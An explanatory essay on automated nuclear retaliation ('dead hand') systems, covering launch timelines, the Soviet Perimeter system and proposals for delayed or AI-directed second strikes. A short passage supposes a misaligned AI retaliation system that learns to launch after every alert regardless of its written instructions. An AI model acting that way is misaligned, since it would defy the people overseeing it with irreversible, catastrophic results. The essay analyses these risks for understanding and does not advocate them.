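# Delayed automated nuclear retaliation by AI: how it could wait, how it could err, and why errors would be final

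## What is a second strike, and why would a state automate it?

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack. States that rely on the threat of a second strike expect it to deter enemies from attacking. A dead hand is a system that orders or enables a second strike when the country's leaders are dead or cut off from their forces. The Soviet Union put one, Perimeter, into service in 1985, and Russia inherited it. There is no public evidence that any country has a dead hand run by AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US general Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state even intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on a launch. Any account of an AI dead hand therefore has to draw on the systems that states have built, published proposals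 and inference.

### Striking back in spite of an attack

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter stated the basic requirement in 1958 in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He was arguing against comparing arsenals by size. One outdated atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete aircraft can destroy many modern bombers and missiles on the ground, so a large arsenal deters little if most of it would not survive a first strike. A lecture by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) draws the same lesson from 1941. The United States had stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines to deter Japan, but they were lined up for takeoff, which made them an attractive target, and Japan struck them first.

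Besides surviving weapons, a second strike requires someone with the authority to use them who is alive, knows roughly what has happened, and can reach the crews. The people, sensors and links that carry warnings to leaders and orders to nuclear forces are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) lists five functions of NC3, taken from the US government's 2022 review of nuclear policy: detecting and characterising an attack, adapting war plans, bringing the president and advisers together, passing on and executing the president's orders, and managing the forces. No single network performs all five, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan.

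American planners hold NC3 to the always/never rule. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never be usable without the president's explicit authorisation. A dead hand strains the "never" requirement because it is designed for the case in which no president is left to authorise a launch.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes US aircraft that can take over if an attack destroys the command centres at the Pentagon or in Omaha. One of these planes is always ready to take off within minutes. Another type can launch land-based missiles itself if the underground control centres stop working. Even with these backups, the command system might not survive a decapitation strike, which is an attack meant to wipe out the political and military leadership and its means of sending launch orders. *MAD Fiction*, by the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair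 (2014), discusses a set of once top-secret American studies obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser. All of them concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could carry out such a strike. The studies date from the Cold War, and the backups have changed since, but Blair still described the US command system as acutely vulnerable in 2018.

### From detection to launch order

The public record on warning and launch is fullest for the United States. Knight-Boyle, who interviewed a former head of US Strategic Command (responsible for nuclear forces), reconstructs the sequence roughly as follows.

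1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the North American air defence command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha and to the Pentagon.
2. Warning teams make a first assessment of how confident they are that an attack is under way, and report it to their commanders within minutes.
3. Officers open an emergency conference. They normally bring in advisers first and then progressively more senior people, but in a massive surprise attack they would probably connect the president immediately.
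4. About ten minutes after launch, ground radars can detect the missiles in mid-flight. The radars stand in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts.
5. The president hears the options, chooses one or none, and proves his identity with a code card.
6. The Pentagon turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute.

Radar confirmation comes late in this list. It is an important check because radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so a fault in one should not appear in the other. But the president may already be on the phone when the radar data arrive, and Knight-Boyle notes that he could decide to launch without waiting for them.

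Missile flight times limit how long a president has to decide on a response. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine closer to shore takes perhaps half that. The service adds that some analysts give the president less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and decide. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) writes that in some situations the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the time for deliberation to six minutes or less.

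A rough subtraction shows where such numbers come from. Waiting for radar takes up the first ten minutes of a 30-minute flight. Blair estimates that up to 400 silo-based missiles could launch within five minutes of the president's order, so the order has to go out about five minutes before impact. That leaves 15 minutes for officers to interpret the radar tracks, find the president and explain the options, possibly while guards are moving him to a bunker. For a submarine missile with a 15-minute flight, the same subtraction leaves no time, although radars might detect such a missile sooner. Ronald Reagan's memoirs, which Blair cites, give a flight time of only six minutes for missiles from Soviet submarines off the American coast, so Washington could be destroyed before anyone had told the president.

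### Fire early, wait, or delegate

A state that expects this kind of attack can plan to launch under attack, which means firing on warning that missiles are coming, before most of them land. (Hays uses the phrase for a launch after the first detonations and calls the earlier option launch on tactical warning.) The state would still have its silo-based missiles, its president and its communications when it fired, but it might be responding to a false warning. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, sets out how much of the flight time is taken up by detecting the attack and physically launching the missiles in response. It quotes the former CIA director Michael Hayden as saying that the resulting system is "not designed to debate the decision."

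General Lee Butler, who once commanded the US strategic forces, put it more strongly. In a passage Blair quotes, he described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Defenders of the option counter, according to the Congressional Research Service, that a president can always choose to wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack. This seems right in ordinary times. It is less convincing in the kind of crisis Hays imagines, in which diplomacy has collapsed, Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles and hackers have spent months inside Western networks, because ambiguous data would then look more like an attack.

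Riding out an attack before deciding whether to retaliate removes much of the danger of a false warning, because the president learns whether the missiles were real. Submarines at sea lose little by the delay, and Blair says they can wait for months for direction. But the attack may destroy silo-based missiles and bombers on the ground, and quite possibly kill the president, before anyone orders retaliation. Blair argued in 2014 that riding out an attack was not a workable option for either superpower during the Cold War because command and communications were too fragile. In 2018 he nonetheless recommended this kind of posture, provided that the United States made protecting its command system the top priority and scrapped its silo-based missiles, which it would otherwise feel pressed to use before losing them. Retaliation therefore depends less on how many missiles survive than on whether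 anyone survives who can order their use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* describes a compromise called "decide under attack", in which the president would choose retaliation at once but delay its execution to a set later hour.

The remaining option is to delegate the decision in advance. Presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan gave military commanders conditional authority to launch, and the United States rolled this back at the end of the Cold War. Blair writes that John F. Kennedy's advisers feared Eisenhower's letters of authority would lead to an unauthorised launch, but Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked them. General Thomas Power, who ran the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, was certain that he could send the launch order himself if communications with the president failed. In Britain, each prime minister writes "letters of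 last resort", which tell the captains of the country's missile submarines what to do if all communications fail. Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent.

Delegating a retaliatory strike to officers weakens political control and leaves the decision to people who are isolated and poorly informed. According to Blair, the Soviet leadership would not accept the loss of central control. It dug deep bunkers and built a dead hand instead of delegating. A machine would not act out of anger or rivalry with politicians, but it would rely on the same poor information, and, depending on the design, there may be nobody who can overrule it.

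Blair writes that planners on both sides came to doubt retaliation of any kind so much that they preferred to strike first in a crisis, while leaders and communications were still intact. This is one scholar's reading of what planners privately thought, and outsiders cannot easily check it. But a country that expects to lose its ability to retaliate does have a reason to strike first.

### The two problems behind a dead hand

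The case for a dead hand rests on two worries, and they call for different machines.

The practical reason to automate a second strike is the risk of decapitation, an attack that kills everyone entitled to order retaliation. A state facing that risk needs some way for the order to reach its forces without them. If the system is reliable and leaders trust it to retaliate even after their deaths, they also have one less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. This is probably the best argument for a dead hand, though it is an inference from the pressures just described.

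A state may also worry that its leaders would not retaliate. The threat of retaliation protects a country before a war, but once the enemy's warheads have landed, the threat has failed, and firing back would kill millions of people without undoing the attack. A surviving leader might well refuse. An attacker who expects that refusal has less to fear, which weakens the threat from the start. A machine that retaliates regardless would remove the leader's choice, though whether enemies would find the threat more believable is disputed.

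Late retaliation could still save lives by destroying weapons the attacker has held back, so the premise that it protects nobody is slightly too strong. US planners pursued this aim, which they called damage limitation. But as Blair notes, it required a posture of attacking pre-emptively, which is little help to a country that fires hours after being attacked.

If a state fears decapitation, the loss of its leaders in a first strike, it may be enough to pass launch authority to a surviving officer in a bunker. But that officer can decline to fire, so there is still doubt about whether the state would retaliate. Only a system that leaves no choice to humans removes that doubt, and it does so by removing the last person who might notice that something is wrong.

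### What a machine might take over

"Automated" can refer to several jobs, and arguments about AI in nuclear command often go wrong because people have different jobs in mind.

Automated warning is decades old. American air-defence computers were processing radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellite systems automatically recognised infrared signatures to separate missile plumes from background clutter, as Hays recounts. People decide how to respond to these warnings.

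In automated advice, the machine also interprets the event, predicts the enemy's next move or recommends a response. Current US plans for AI fall into this category. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people keeping authority over it. He also spoke of adopting AI into the nuclear systems architecture, which may conflict with Shanahan's finding that no state intends to integrate AI directly, depending on what counts as "directly". Hays, writing a few months after Shanahan, says that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI at the critical points of decision.

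Automated transmission carries an order that a person has already given. During the Cold War, a few American missiles carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. A launch crew would read the order aloud into a recorder, and the missile would broadcast it in flight. A rule for the American silo-based missiles comes closer to a dead hand. As Blair described it in 2014, a single two-person crew can "vote" to launch its squadron of fifty missiles. If the other four crews are dead or do not veto the vote, the missiles launch without further human action when a timer runs out at least thirty minutes later.

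A system is a dead hand in the full sense when the decision is automated, meaning that the system itself determines that an attack has happened and orders retaliation. Hays places an AI-directed strike without human authorisation or veto in the highest of his three risk categories, and maintenance scheduling in the lowest. The highest category also includes AI advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they are short of time. Shanahan describes this tendency, automation bias, as over-trust in machines that grows worse under stress and ambiguity. A president with six minutes and one machine's assessment could formally make the decision while in practice deferring to the machine.

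Developers build most current AI through machine learning, training a program on examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Such a system can do the wrong thing even when all its components are working.

Goal misspecification occurs when a stated objective or rule fails to capture what its designers wanted. A system with the rule "retaliate if the capital falls silent" would be following that rule if it retaliated after a power failure cut off the capital's communications.

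A trained system is misaligned when its aims or dispositions differ from those its developers intended. A system trained only on exercises that ended in a launch might learn to launch at the end of every alert, regardless of its written instructions.

Rewriting the rule can cure a misspecified goal. It may do nothing for a misaligned system, because the unwanted behaviour comes from the training.

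## How did the Soviet Perimeter system work, and did it allow leaders to wait?

Perimeter is the closest thing to a test case for a dead hand, because the Soviet Union built it and kept it in service. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it and spent 30 years in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces and General Staff, later said publicly that it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from firing too early. Moscow has not published the records that might confirm this, so how far to trust accounts of Perimeter depends a good deal on who gave them and how they could have known.

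### Origins

Accounts of Perimeter often start with Ronald Reagan. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), which draws on interviews with Yarynich, describes Moscow's alarm at Reagan's plan for missile defence. The shield could never stop thousands of missiles, but it might stop the few that survived an American first strike. In December 1983, the United States installed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners assumed that these would hit 10 to 15 minutes after radar detected them.

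The Soviet leadership ordered Perimeter before the Pershings were deployed, so the Pershings cannot be the reason for it, though they may have made it seem more urgent. According to Missilery.info, a website on missile history, a government decree of 30 August 1974 assigned the project to the Yuzhnoye design bureau, which was to build a rocket that carried a powerful radio transmitter and could pass launch orders to every missile on alert. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a page on the journalist David Hoffman's website, traces the fear of decapitation to the time of Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country from 1964 to 1982.

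Perimeter is a backup to the ordinary command system, Kazbek. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, explains that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff carry Kazbek's portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases". Permission to use nuclear weapons takes effect only when codes arrive from at least two of the three. This guards against one reckless leader, but a single strike on Moscow might kill all three.

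### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched about 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like a routine test. Blair (1993) explained their purpose in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, using interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter.

The General Staff began the exercise by sending an activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket, which carried a transmitter, flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One SS-18 left its silo and headed for a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, calls this the system's first operational test.

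It is also the best-documented episode in Perimeter's history, because American sensors recorded the launches and US officials corroborated key details of what the Russians told Blair. But it shows only that the transmission worked. The General Staff was alive and had started the exercise itself, and no bomb had gone off. Blair's account doesn't indicate that the detonation sensors played a part or that anyone in a bunker had to make a decision.

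Some details in the sources conflict. Blair says an SS-20 carried the transmitter, while other accounts describe the command rocket as a modified SS-17, though the test may just have used a substitute. He also says the command rockets fly for 30 minutes, which is shorter than the gap between the two launches, and does not explain the difference. Thompson says Perimeter entered service in 1985, while Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, says 1986. Small mismatches like these are common in the record on Perimeter and are a reason to distrust any account that is very precise about its inner workings.

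### The reported sequence

Thompson gives the fullest account of Perimeter's logic, and Blair adds some of the engineering. Put together, the sequence runs as follows.

1. **Activation.** The system lies semi-dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. According to Blair, the activation message contains part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise withholds so that lower ranks cannot launch missiles on their own.
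2. **Detonation check.** Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. **Contact check.** If the sensors register an explosion, the system tests whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order retaliation is still alive.
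4. **Transfer.** If the links are dead, authority to launch passes immediately to the crew on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. **Broadcast.** If the crew goes ahead, command rockets fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order. The surviving missiles fire on receiving it, and their local crews need do nothing.

Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, as quoted by the defence news site Warrior Maven, lists similar conditions. Leaders must have given a "permission sanction", there must be seismic evidence of nuclear strikes, and all communications must have failed. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes a "preliminary command" that the leadership could issue once the early-warning system had detected an attack. The "permission sanction" and the "preliminary command" look like different names for the activation message in Blair's account.

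The timer in the contact check runs when there is still contact with Moscow, and the system shuts down when it ends. If there is no contact, none of these accounts describes a pause before the crew receives authority to launch. Any waiting happens earlier, while the leaders are alive and hold off on ordering a launch. Perimeter therefore seems to lack the period, found in modern proposals for delayed retaliation, when someone could still cancel an order already given.

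### How much the machine decided

Blair's 1993 article gives the machine the largest role. He wrote that a small team has to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest is "totally automated". Electronic equipment detects the explosions and the loss of contact, then composes a launch order with unlock codes. A buried antenna sends the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which launch automatically.

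Yarynich insisted that Perimeter was never fully autonomous. He told Thompson that if there are explosions and all communications have failed, the people in the bunker "can" launch, and he stressed the word "can". In Hoffman's account, three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground make the decision. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) also describes a semi-automated system with three officers.

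These accounts conflict less than they seem to. All of them put people in the bunker, and Blair's "mechanical procedures" might be the same turn of a key that Yarynich considered a choice. Much of the automation Blair described comes after that point, in the rockets and the missile fields. In 2007 the journalist Ron Rosenbaum quoted Blair as calling the system "semi-automatic", which is close to the other two accounts. Because of the automation after the bunker, the last people who could refuse are all in one room. An officer at a missile silo who suspected a mistake might have no way of stopping his own missile.

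The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system with no crew. Yarynich said that before 1985 designers had produced several systems that could retaliate without human involvement, and that the high command rejected them all. According to Hoffman's website, the Soviets drew up a fully automatic system and then reconsidered.

Other former officials gave conflicting accounts. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, points to declassified interviews that raise the possibility of a fully automatic system, though some interviewees doubted that the Soviet Union had ever fully deployed it. BDM, an American defence contractor, conducted such interviews in the early 1990s. General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, told BDM that Russia had a system, triggered by light, radioactivity and pressure, that would launch all its missiles automatically. General Andrian Danilevich,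 who had advised the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger but dropped it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, said designers had worked out such a system but Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, said a dead hand was in operation by the early 1980s but someone had to activate it manually.

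The simplest way to reconcile most of these accounts is to suppose that the men were describing two designs, an automatic one that the high command rejected and a crewed one that it accepted. Korobushin's account is harder to reconcile because he said Russia had the kind of machine that, according to Surikov, he had argued against. One guess is that he was describing Perimeter and left out the crew.

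On balance the evidence favours a human crew. Yarynich worked on the system, and Hoffman's book draws largely on Katayev's papers. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a record of Hoffman's October 2009 talk, those papers include meticulous technical notebooks. But these sources are not fully independent. Katayev is a source for both Hoffman's book and one of the BDM interviews, and Yarynich and Blair had both been writing about Perimeter since 1993.

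The decree, the command rocket, the 1984 launches and the system's existence are reasonably well documented. The evidence for the sequence of checks, the crew's freedom to refuse and the rejected automatic design is what former insiders remembered or wrote down. The rest is mostly guesswork, including how many explosions the system must register, the exact length of the timer, and the often repeated claim that Perimeter also monitors military radio traffic for signs that a war is under way.

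### The case for switching it on and waiting

In Yarynich's argument, a Soviet leader is told that radar has detected what may be incoming missiles, and he has perhaps ten minutes to decide what to do. If he fires, he could start a nuclear war because of a false alarm, such as a flock of geese, but he fears that if he waits, his country may never strike back.

Perimeter is supposed to let a leader wait after a radar warning without fear of losing the ability to retaliate. He can switch it on instead of launching on poor evidence. If the warning is false, no warheads land and the system stands down. If it is real, he dies, but retaliation can still follow. Yarynich told Thompson that the system exists "to avoid a tragic mistake."

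This is a good argument, because a leader can switch the system off again but cannot recall a missile, so activating it by mistake is much safer than launching by mistake. The evidence also improves if he waits. A distant launch appears in Moscow as a patch of heat on a satellite image or a track on a radar screen. Thompson notes that a faulty radar, a flock of geese and a misread military exercise had each caused trouble, and in September 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds produced a false alarm that Stanislav Petrov did not believe. A nuclear explosion on home soil is much harder to mistake, because it shakes the ground, produces a pressure wave and releases radiation.

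The former Soviet space official Alexander Zheleznyakov gave Thompson a more political explanation, saying that Perimeter was there "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because revenge was certain whatever happened. A general's best argument for firing at once is that hesitating means never retaliating at all, but a leader who trusts Perimeter has no reason to accept it.

The idea also fits Podvig's account of Soviet planning. He writes that since the early 1970s, the main plan for the strategic forces had been to ride out an attack and then retaliate, with reserve command posts and many communication channels to make this possible. This need not contradict Blair's judgement that riding out an attack was unworkable. A military that planned to ride out an attack but doubted that its command system would survive would have good reason to build something like Perimeter.

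However, Perimeter allowed leaders to wait only until the missiles would have landed, which was 10 to 15 minutes for a Pershing and around half an hour for a missile from the United States. That is long enough to expose a false radar signal, but not to find out who set off an explosion or why.

### Secrecy, activation and the crew

It is unclear whether Perimeter ever restrained Soviet leaders. Thompson reports Yarynich's view that it did so well during the tensest days of the Cold War, but it entered service in 1985, after the Pershing deployment and the Petrov alarm, which counts against his view. No published account names a crisis in which a Soviet leader switched it on and held his fire as a result. The lack of a known example is weak evidence because so much remains secret, but it means the argument that Perimeter allowed leaders to wait rests on two men's recollection of what the designers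 wanted.

The standard complaint about Perimeter is that it was kept secret, like the Soviet doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which therefore fails to deter anyone. The complaint has some merit. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Thompson he had never heard of Perimeter, and Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the Soviet arms negotiators when it was created, said nobody had told him either. Thompson attributes the secrecy partly to Soviet fear that the Americans would find a way to disable the system.

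Secrecy weakens Yarynich's argument less, because Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders even if American leaders had never heard of it. But it could restrain only the people who knew about it. If the military hid it from Soviet negotiators, other influential Soviet officials may not have known either. Those who did know also had to believe it would work, and the declassified interviews that Smith describes include doubts about its reliability. A leader who shared those doubts would still have felt pressure to fire.

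Switching Perimeter on carries its own risk. In Blair's account, activation sends part of the unlock codes out of the General Staff's control and lets the radio station operate autonomously. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow, otherwise a local catastrophe, could then pass authority to the bunker crew if it also cut the lines to the General Staff. Blair thought the chance of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly higher in a crisis, when a leader would turn Perimeter on.

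A leader who follows Yarynich's advice is therefore less likely to fire on a false warning, but somewhat more likely to set off a chain of events that he cannot stop if he is cut off. That seems a good trade if the system is on for only a few minutes, but a worse one if he finds it so reassuring that he leaves it on through weeks of tension. The new danger requires both an explosion and a loss of contact, which are unlikely to coincide within a few minutes.

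That leaves the crew as the last safeguard. Thompson asked Yarynich what would happen if a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together made the system falsely detect a war. Yarynich answered that there would still be at least one human hand to prevent disaster. But the crew in the bunker would know little more than that the sensors had registered explosions and the General Staff was not answering. They might not know who had attacked, how many weapons had landed, or whether a surviving leader was trying to arrange a ceasefire.

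Imbrie and Buchanan recount in *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* that Petrov was able to gather information from other stations before he decided. The Perimeter bunker crew, by contrast, gets its authority because contact has failed. Thompson adds that the person in charge might be a senior minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old just out of a military academy, and that soldiers are trained to follow checklists.

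When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker, he replied: "I cannot say if I would push the button." His answer slightly weakens his own case, because Perimeter lets a leader wait calmly only if he is confident that retaliation will follow his death, and Yarynich, who helped build the system, could not promise that it would. If the accounts of the rejected designs are right, the Soviet high command could have removed that doubt by removing the crew, but chose to keep them.

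### Perimeter in 2026

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists but have said little else about it. In 2011 General Sergey Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the forces, warned that the system might become ineffective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. He has also said that it is functioning and has been improved, though according to Warrior Maven it is unclear what he meant by "functioning" or "improved". In November 2020 Vladimir Putin announced a command post built to withstand a nuclear attack (The Moscow Times, 2020).

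Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's security council, brought up the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to new positions, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"*. Medvedev's remark was a threat and is not evidence of the system's technical state.

The most substantial new evidence appeared in September 2026. The Danish outlet Danwatch, working with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, an investigative group founded by the exiled Kremlin opponent Mikhail Khodorkovsky, examined more than two million Russian procurement documents. They found thousands of orders for Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. *Rusia ar moderniza un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali* (Dima, 2026) lists some of the military's orders from 2018 onwards: about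 22,000 tonnes of steel, more than 56,000 tonnes of cement, 600 kilometres of electrical cable, and filters against radioactive particles. The Kremlin did not answer the journalists' questions.

Danwatch presented the work as the reactivation of a dormant system. Podvig, whom the Dossier Center quotes in its own story, rejects this, saying the system was never switched off. He accepts that Russia has recently completed a significant upgrade of the bunker, but sees no sign that the basic principles of Russian command and control have changed. His reading seems better because it agrees with what Karakayev said in 2011, and because orders for steel and cement are evidence of a stronger bunker but cannot show how the system inside it makes decisions.

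There is no credible public evidence that Russia has added AI to Perimeter. Ryabikhin mentions a claim that AI software forms the system's core, but he calls it unconfirmed and says Perimeter's characteristics are unknown. The headline of Imbrie and Buchanan's article calls the Soviet system an AI, but they describe it as a series of if-then commands and class it among "expert systems", programs that apply rules written by people. Computer scientists of the 1980s regarded expert systems as a form of AI, which might be how the rumour began. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei* repeats a statement from the 2026 investigation that the modernised system is highly automated, but the same could be said of the version Blair described in 1993.

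Evidence of automation is firmer for the Soviet early-warning satellites that might prompt a leader to switch Perimeter on. According to Ryabikhin, their designers planned a visual channel so that an operator could assess the missile situation alongside the automatic system, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists write and test the algorithm, whereas an operator has less training and is subject to emotion.

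## How would an AI-run system wait before retaliating?

Perimeter let Soviet leaders delay a launch order, but no published account describes a pause after authority had passed to the bunker crew. An AI-run system that waited would need such a pause. Nobody appears to have published a complete design for this kind of system, but its parts have been proposed separately, mostly in American articles: an order that takes effect hours later, a rule of holding fire until a nuclear weapon explodes, and software that picks a response from a list. The people who proposed these parts had different aims, and at least one of them would probably object to combining them.

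### An order that takes effect later

The idea of a pause comes from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded North American air defence. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) considers whether an attack is real and whether the president fires at once. Holding fire during a false alarm is only a close call, and firing back at a real attack is what the policy promises. The two disasters are failing to respond to a real attack because the data were unclear, and launching unrecallable missiles at a country that has done nothing. Winnefeld has watched many exercises and thinks a president is very likely to be uncertain in those minutes. Forcing an uncertain president to choose between firing now and doing nothing makes both disasters more likely.

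His extra option is "decide under attack". The president orders a strike that will begin a few hours later, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any silo-based missiles that survive. If no warheads arrive, the president cancels the strike through a command system that still works because nobody attacked it. If the attack is real and kills him, the strike goes ahead, but if he survives, he can change the response based on what he has learned. He can still fire immediately when he is certain.

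Winnefeld admits one remaining risk, which would require a false warning, a presidential order, and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or the incapacity of a president with no successor available. He considers the odds minuscule, which is reasonable if the events are unrelated.

He also insists that his option is not a dead hand, because "the decision would not be automatic" and the president would remain in control. This is true when the president gives the order, since a person has looked at a particular warning and chosen a particular strike. It is less true a few hours later if the president is dead and nobody has replaced him, because the strike then goes ahead without anyone reconsidering it.

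*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) applies decide under attack to hacking and machine learning. In its scenario for 2028, a technician at an American warning base has less than two minutes to assess an incoming missile. He can no longer check alarms against the raw sensor data, because new machine-learning tools have put it out of his reach. Hackers might also hide real missiles from the sensors or make the sensors show missiles that don't exist. A delayed order makes it less useful for an attacker to try to paralyse the president with doubt, because the strike can still follow. It also makes faking an attack less useful to a terrorist, because the president cancels the order when no warheads arrive.

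Falcone and colleagues also suggest that the president match the preparations to his confidence in the warning. He could ready the submarines and silo-based missiles but leave the bombers on the ground, which would look less threatening if the warning proved false. He could then use the delay to recall the order, scale it down, or check where the weapon came from. They concede that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly across several systems, provoke the order and then cut communications. They argue that some other link would probably still work, since no bombs would have fallen.

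Their version waits for better evidence before responding, such as agreement among more sensors or a confirmed impact. Winnefeld's strike needs no further evidence and goes ahead when its hours-long delay ends, unless someone cancels it. If no information arrives, only Winnefeld's strike would happen, a difference they don't discuss.

### Holding fire until a detonation

The simplest policy of retaliating only after proof of an attack predates both articles. Phillips and Starr (2006), in *Change "Launch on Warning" Policy*, call it "Retaliatory Launch Only After Detonation", or RLOAD. Alan Phillips, a physicist and physician who had done wartime radar research, had worked out the procedure in an earlier paper for the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares.

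Under RLOAD, the warning process runs as it does now, but the president decides in advance whether to retaliate if a detonation occurs, as Phillips explains in *Ploughshares working paper 02-1*. Launch crews then complete every step except the last. If detectors report a nuclear explosion at about the predicted time of impact, the crews fire, probably within a minute. If that time passes without an explosion, they reverse the preparations and return to peacetime readiness.

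Detectors for nuclear explosions already exist. In 1960 a planning board of the US National Security Council called for a reliable bomb alarm to give early confirmation of missile hits, and the government installed one near military sites and big cities. American satellites also monitor for nuclear explosions. Phillips and Starr would send these signals directly to the launch silos as well as to the command centres, so that destroying the command centres would not prevent retaliation.

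They argue that RLOAD barely weakens deterrence. Each side had about 2,000 warheads ready to launch, and they thought fewer than 100 of these, or 5 per cent, could do unacceptable damage. No attacker could count on destroying more than 95 per cent within seconds of the first explosion. Phillips is less sure about electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can wreck electronics. In *Questions and Answers About No Launch on Warning*, from the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, he accepts that damage to satellites might be a weak point, but he is confident that a pulse could not stop the retaliatory missiles from launching.

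RLOAD would deal with the false alarms that have actually happened, because none of them came with an explosion. Phillips and Starr go a little too far, though, when they write that the risk of war from a false warning becomes zero if both sides adopt it. Phillips himself records that faults in the old bomb alarm caused at least one spurious alert, and a real explosion can have a cause other than an attack. RLOAD delays retaliation by only a few minutes compared with launch under attack, so it does not by itself give anyone hours to think.

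### AI for the sake of speed

The best-known proposal to put AI in charge of retaliation aims for speed rather than delay. In a 2019 article available on Air University's website, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed US Air Force courses on nuclear command, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave a president too little time to respond, a problem they call "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut that to minutes. They quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch.

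They propose that the president choose responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, decide which approved option fits it and direct the forces. They say this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, describes this as a move from detect-decide-direct to decide-detect-direct. He fears that an attack could disable both the "thick line", the full peacetime communications network, and the "thin line", the hardened part meant to survive, before a president gives any order.

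Five years later, the two men described the system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would work through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president which of those responses best fits the attack. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, match the strike to the closest scenario and authorise the response itself. The president might switch to automatic in a crisis and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different design would perform each AI function, and an assessment would be passed on only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a human would have to step in.

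This scheme does not require the machine to wait. It is unclear what happens if the algorithms disagree in automatic mode and the humans are dead, which is the situation a dead hand is meant for. Lowther and McGiffin say their approach avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president has already decided. But that decision covers only how to respond to a given kind of attack. The software determines whether an attack is happening and what kind it is, and an error there could cause a war.

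O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes both the claim that new weapons leave leaders too little warning and the proposal to automate retaliation in response. He argues that over long distances a hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning, although they cannot tell where it will land. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but not the command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines off the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but that has been true for decades. He seems right about gliders and torpedoes, but the cruise-missile threat, though old, could still leave a president with no warning.

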